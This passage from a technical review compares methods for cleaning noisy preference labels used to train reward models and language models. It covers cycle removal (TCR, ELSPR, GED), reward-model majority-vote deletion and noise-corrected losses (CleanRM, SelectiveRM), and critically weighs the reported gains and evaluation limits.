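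## Tests of cleaning methods on preference data

Researchers clean preference labels in two main ways. Some methods delete labels until the comparison graph has no cycles, which is the problem the hardness results describe. Others look for labels that are probably wrong, whether or not they contradict other labels. Removing cycles has improved trained models slightly, in tests that rely almost entirely on AI judges. Methods that look for wrong labels can help more, including with human labels, but many of them make the trained model worse.

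### A greedy heuristic on six labels

Liu and colleagues remove cycles during reinforcement learning with a method called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR). An AI judge first compares every pair of responses to a prompt. TCR then orders the responses with the greedy heuristic by Eades, Lin and Smyth and deletes the labels that violate this order. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining labels.

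In the example with four responses, the labels are A over B, B over C, C over A, A over D, C over D and D over B. The heuristic works as follows:

1. Every response has at least one win and one loss, so none has an obvious place at the top or bottom. A and C each have one more win than losses, and B and D each have one fewer. The heuristic picks one of the two leaders, say C, and puts it first.
2. The labels among the other three are A over B, A over D and D over B. A has no losses left, so it comes next. B has no wins, so it goes last.
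3. D takes the remaining place. The order C, A, D, B violates only B over C, so TCR deletes that label.

The rewards are 2 for C, 1 for A, −1 for D and −2 for B. Without cleaning, A and C would both get 1, and B and D would both get −1.

If the heuristic starts with A instead, it deletes two labels, C over A and one more to break the remaining cycle among the other three responses.

With four responses and at most one label per pair, the heuristic can miss the optimum only on graphs with this structure. It deletes two labels only if it first picks a response that lost a comparison and the remaining three form a cycle. The response it picks can have the largest surplus only if it beats two of those three, and the third, which beats it, then has the same surplus. The heuristic fails only when it picks the wrong one of the two tied responses, and it then deletes two labels instead of one. Current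 judges produced cycles on at most 8.2 percent of prompts with four responses, so with random tie-breaking the heuristic would miss the optimum on at most 4.1 percent of them.

Liu and colleagues simulated larger groups, with 8 to 12 responses and flip rates from 10 to 30 percent, but didn't measure this gap for them. They could have computed the exact optimum, since dynamic programming considers only about 25,000 choices for 12 responses. On average, 85 percent of the labels that the heuristic deleted were wrong, compared with 20 percent of all labels. The simulation doesn't show how many wrong labels the heuristic kept.

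### The effect of removing cycles on a trained model

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with the larger Qwen3-32B as judge. They then tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, using GPT-4.1 to compare its responses with those of a baseline. The table shows the win rate for several ways of computing rewards, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

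| Reward | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won, no cleaning | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Break cycles by deleting random labels | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Break cycles by reversing random labels | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank on all labels | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR's lead of 1.3 points over no cleaning is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Comparing HodgeRank with the share of comparisons won gives another reason for caution. When the judge compares every pair, HodgeRank's score for a response is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. The training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group, so the two methods give the same training signal, except perhaps in how they count ties. Their results still differ by 0.9 points, so chance or the treatment of ties can produce a difference about two-thirds as large as TCR's lead.

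TCR also changes the training signal only for groups with cycles or ties, because it deletes nothing from a consistent group. Cycles may be more common during training than on the test set where Liu and colleagues measured them, because all the responses in a training group come from the same model, and judges contradict themselves more often when responses are similar in quality.

The evidence is stronger on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4.1 scores out of 10. TCR raised the score on first replies from 7.58 to 8.06 for Qwen3-14B, and from 6.89 to 7.46 for Qwen3-8B with a different training algorithm. Both differences are much larger than the variation between runs. However, Qwen3-14B also reached 7.93 when the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing responses.

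Liu and colleagues also compared TCR with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, trained on 40 million preference pairs that people and AI curated together. Qwen3-8B scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard with TCR and 50.0 with the Skywork model. But it also scored 51.9 with uncleaned comparisons from TCR's judge, so most of TCR's 2.5-point lead can't come from removing cycles.

### More consistent judges

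Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, removed cycles from preference labels and then trained an AI judge on the remaining labels. The labels came from Qwen2.5-Max, which compared answers from 14 language models and judged each pair in both orders. ELSPR finds the strongly connected components of the comparison graph and ranks the responses within each by their number of wins, treating responses with equal numbers of wins as tied. It keeps only the labels that agree with this ranking.

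This rule can delete far more labels than necessary. In the six-label example, A and C have two wins each, and B and D have one each. One deletion would have been enough, but ELSPR would delete three labels: B over C, as well as C over A and D over B, which contradict the ties.

On the actual data, ELSPR removed about 20 percent of the labels. Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on all the labels, on the cleaned labels, and on a random 80 percent. They then had each copy judge responses from seven other language models, and measured the share of responses that belonged to a component with contradictory judgments. The average share was 59.9 percent after training on all the labels, 60.1 percent after random deletion, and 46.7 percent after cleaning. These figures aren't comparable with the cycle rates in other studies, because they count a judgment that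 changes with the order of the responses as two opposite labels.

The new judge was therefore more consistent, and not simply because it had less training data. But its agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent on average, a difference of about four questions out of roughly 650. Yu and colleagues don't report human agreement for the judge trained after random deletion, so even this small gain may not come from removing contradictions. Qwen2.5-Max, which had supplied the labels, agreed with the annotators 68.9 percent of the time.

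A different kind of consistency seems to matter more to users. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models can match a response to the right one of two similar prompts, such as "What does RAM stand for?" and "What does ROM stand for?". Given a prompt and two responses, the models chose the right response 54 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for people. Training a reward model on such examples made the resulting chatbot's answers more useful. This approach adds labels with a clear right answer instead of deleting contradictory ones.

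### Combining several judges

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pool the votes of several small AI judges before removing cycles. Their method, GED, weights each arrow by its vote margin, then applies the same greedy heuristic as TCR. It ranks each response by how many others are reachable from it along the remaining arrows.

In one experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question from five benchmarks, and three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters helped choose one. The average score was 53.7 when the answer with the most votes was chosen, 54.9 with the pooled graph, and 56.1 when GED also removed cycles. Removing cycles also helped when Qwen2-72B judged its own answers. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 61.0 to 68.9 percent, or about 13 more problems solved. This is some of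 the best evidence for removing cycles, because HumanEval scores each program by running tests instead of using another AI model's ratings.

Hu and colleagues prove that GED recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges and their errors are independent. But for ten responses with a full order and a flip rate of 25 percent, the proof guarantees a 95 percent chance of success only with about 240 judges. With that many independent judges, simple majority votes would almost always be right and would leave almost no cycles to remove.

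They also used GED to choose training data and compared it with other methods, including ContraSolver, a 2024 method for resolving contradictions in a language model's own preferences. For each of 5,000 prompts, a language model wrote eight responses, and they fine-tuned two smaller models on the response that each method selected. A reward model then scored the results.

| Selected response | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
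|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.1 | 61.3 |
| Longest | 66.7 | 62.5 |
| ContraSolver's choice | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| GED's choice | 67.2 | 63.0 |

Each number is the mean of four test scores. For Mistral-7B, Hu and colleagues print averages for ContraSolver and GED that are half a point higher than the mean of the four scores. GED beat the simple rule of picking the longest response by only half a point. The experiment doesn't include models trained on the pooled votes with the cycles left in, so the gain could come entirely from using three judges.

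Other work from 2024, such as *Aligning with Logic*, treats cycles as part of a broader problem of logical consistency in language models' preferences.

### Labels that reward models reject

Human-labeled datasets often have only one pair of responses per prompt, so there are no cycles to remove and cleaning needs another sign of error. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* (2024) trained several reward models on a dataset and then scored the same data with them. A label is suspect if the models, on average, still score the rejected response higher. This works only if the models haven't memorized the label.

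In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared this method with 12 others on four public datasets, without adding errors to the data. None of the 13 methods removes cycles. Some use an AI judge or a group of reward models to check each label, and others filter the data by features such as prompt variety. Yeh and Li then trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit preference labels without a separate reward model. They used a reward model to score the trained model's responses.

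The best method deleted a label if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The table compares this method with reversing the same labels and with a filter that keeps 6,000 varied prompts without checking the labels.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Delete suspect labels | Reverse suspect labels | Keep varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (human labels) | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.77 |
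| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (both) | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 7.17 |
| HelpSteer2 (human labels) | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.68 |

Across 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the score in 22 of 52 cases. Deleting labels by majority vote was the only method that raised it on all four datasets. Deletion beat reversal in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. A mistaken deletion only loses a correct label, while a mistaken reversal also adds a wrong one. Random reversals also did slightly worse than random deletions in the TCR experiments.

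A higher score doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong. Keeping only varied prompts helped on three of the four datasets (last column), even though this filter ignores the labels. The main comparison doesn't include random deletion, which would have been a useful control. Both the cleaning and the scoring used reward models, so shared biases could have inflated the results.

In a second evaluation, GPT-4o rated the model trained after majority-vote deletion as better than or tied with the model trained on the original data in 65 to 77 percent of comparisons. But two equally good models would also score above 50 percent on this measure, because ties count in favor of both.

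*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to interpret a reward model's disagreement with people. The study examined the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic-HH and an open reward model trained on them. The model still preferred the rejected response in 26 percent of pairs. Revel and colleagues then asked GPT-4 Turbo which responses were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34 percent of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times.

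Two separately trained models tend to reject the same human labels. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous entries in the dataset. Some of the rejected labels may be mistakes, but the models could also share a bias, such as a preference for confident language. Deleting every label that both models reject would make the data agree better with AI models, but not necessarily with people.

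### Correcting the loss for random errors

Instead of deleting suspect labels, we can keep them all and change the loss so that random errors cancel out on average. If every label has the same flip rate p, the corrected loss is

[(1 − p) × loss on the recorded label − p × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2p).

At a flip rate of 25 percent, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.5 times the loss on the opposite label. The recorded label is right 75 percent of the time, so on average the loss on the correct label has weight 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and the loss on the wrong label has weight 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.

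This correction doesn't stop a large model from memorizing label errors. The Bradley-Terry loss on the opposite label equals the loss on the recorded label plus the score gap, so at a flip rate of 25 percent the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus half the score gap. If a pair has only one label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the gap grows, so it pushes the model toward the recorded label even harder than the ordinary loss does. The errors cancel only if the model has to treat many similar pairs alike.

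The CleanRM method from Pan and colleagues uses a corrected loss for good-or-bad ratings of single responses. A small network estimates two flip rates for each response, one for good ratings and one for bad ones, and CleanRM uses these rates to turn the noisy ratings into estimates of the true ones. It then compares the estimates with the ratings of similar responses in a small verified set, and adjusts the network to reduce the distance between them. It measures this distance with optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another.

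*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduces a related method, SelectiveRM, that doesn't need verified ratings. It matches recorded ratings with the reward model's predictions and penalizes a match more when the two responses or their ratings differ more. SelectiveRM only has to match a chosen share of the data, so it drops the ratings that conflict most with predictions for similar responses. The best share to keep is about one minus the error rate, but developers don't know the error rate for real data.

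Pan and colleagues tested both methods on three public datasets. They reduced the ratings to good or bad, set aside 5 percent as verified, and injected errors into the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the clean test ratings that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
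|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each response helped much more than using one rate for all. However, the injected errors were designed to vary from response to response, as CleanRM assumes. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but other methods had a lower average absolute error on each.

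The improvements carried over to language models trained with the reward models. After reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF ratings, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests. It scored 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairwise labels for future work.

The SelectiveRM paper also uses Cleanlab, an error-detection program, to estimate how many errors public datasets already contain. The estimates are between 1 and 6 percent for the three datasets in the table, 39 percent for Anthropic-HH, and 48 percent for SHP, a dataset of comparisons between Reddit comments. The experiments used the three datasets with low estimates so that the original ratings could be treated as correct. Neither SelectiveRM nor CleanRM has therefore been shown to clean the datasets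 that appear to contain the most errors.

The highest estimates may also be misleading. Cleanlab checked 321,600 items in Anthropic-HH, exactly twice the number of pairs. This suggests it treated each response separately, labeling it good if the annotator chose it and bad otherwise. A good response that lost to a better one would then look like an error, even though the annotator ranked the pair correctly.

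In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues proposed a method that estimates each annotator's reliability, infers the most likely true label for each pair, and gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. They report better results than with common training methods. The method needs several annotations per pair and treats all disagreement as noise.

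### What limited the results

| Method | Source of labels | Errors | Result without cleaning and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCR | AI judge | natural | Arena-Hard win rate: 51.6 and 52.9 |
| ELSPR | AI judge | natural | agreement with people: 66.5% and 67.1% |
| GED | three AI judges | natural | average score of chosen answers: 54.9 and 56.1 |
| Majority-vote deletion | people, AI or both | natural | reward on Anthropic-HH: 6.00 and 7.29 |
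| CleanRM | people, AI or both | injected | R² on HelpSteer: −0.19 and 0.34 |

The measures are too different for the table to show which approach is better, and none of these studies tests both approaches on the same labels. A group of reward models can detect a wrong label on an isolated pair, which removing cycles can't do, but removing cycles doesn't require other models that already score responses accurately.

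Computational hardness didn't limit any of these results. TCR's heuristic takes almost no time compared with the judge, which needs 1 to 10 seconds for a group of up to eight responses. GED and ELSPR used heuristics on groups of 10 and 14 responses. Dynamic programming would have required checking about 5,000 and 115,000 choices for groups of these sizes, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly.

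None of these studies trained one model on the exact maximum consistent subset and another on a heuristic's approximation, so they provide no evidence that exact optimization leads to a better model. In the closest comparison, TCR's heuristic beat random deletion by 1.3 points, or about two standard errors. An exact algorithm could improve on the heuristic only in the few groups where the heuristic fails. For groups of four, the difference is at most one label on about 4 percent of prompts, so the effect would probably be too small to detect with five training runs.

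Annotation cost was a more serious constraint. Finding cycles requires comparing many pairs of responses to the same prompt. GED needed 135 judgments per question (45 pairs, each judged by three judges), and ELSPR needed 182 (91 pairs, each compared in both orders). Paying people for so many judgments would be expensive, which helps explain why all three studies of cycle removal used AI judges. We don't know whether their results would hold for human labels, where cycles are more likely to come from real differences of opinion.

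Neither approach had a reliable ground truth. With natural errors, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers have to judge a cleaning method by the model it produces, usually with the help of another AI model. Researchers who inject errors know which labels they changed, but those errors follow a pattern the researchers chose. Any bias that all annotators share would also remain in the original labels, which are treated as correct.
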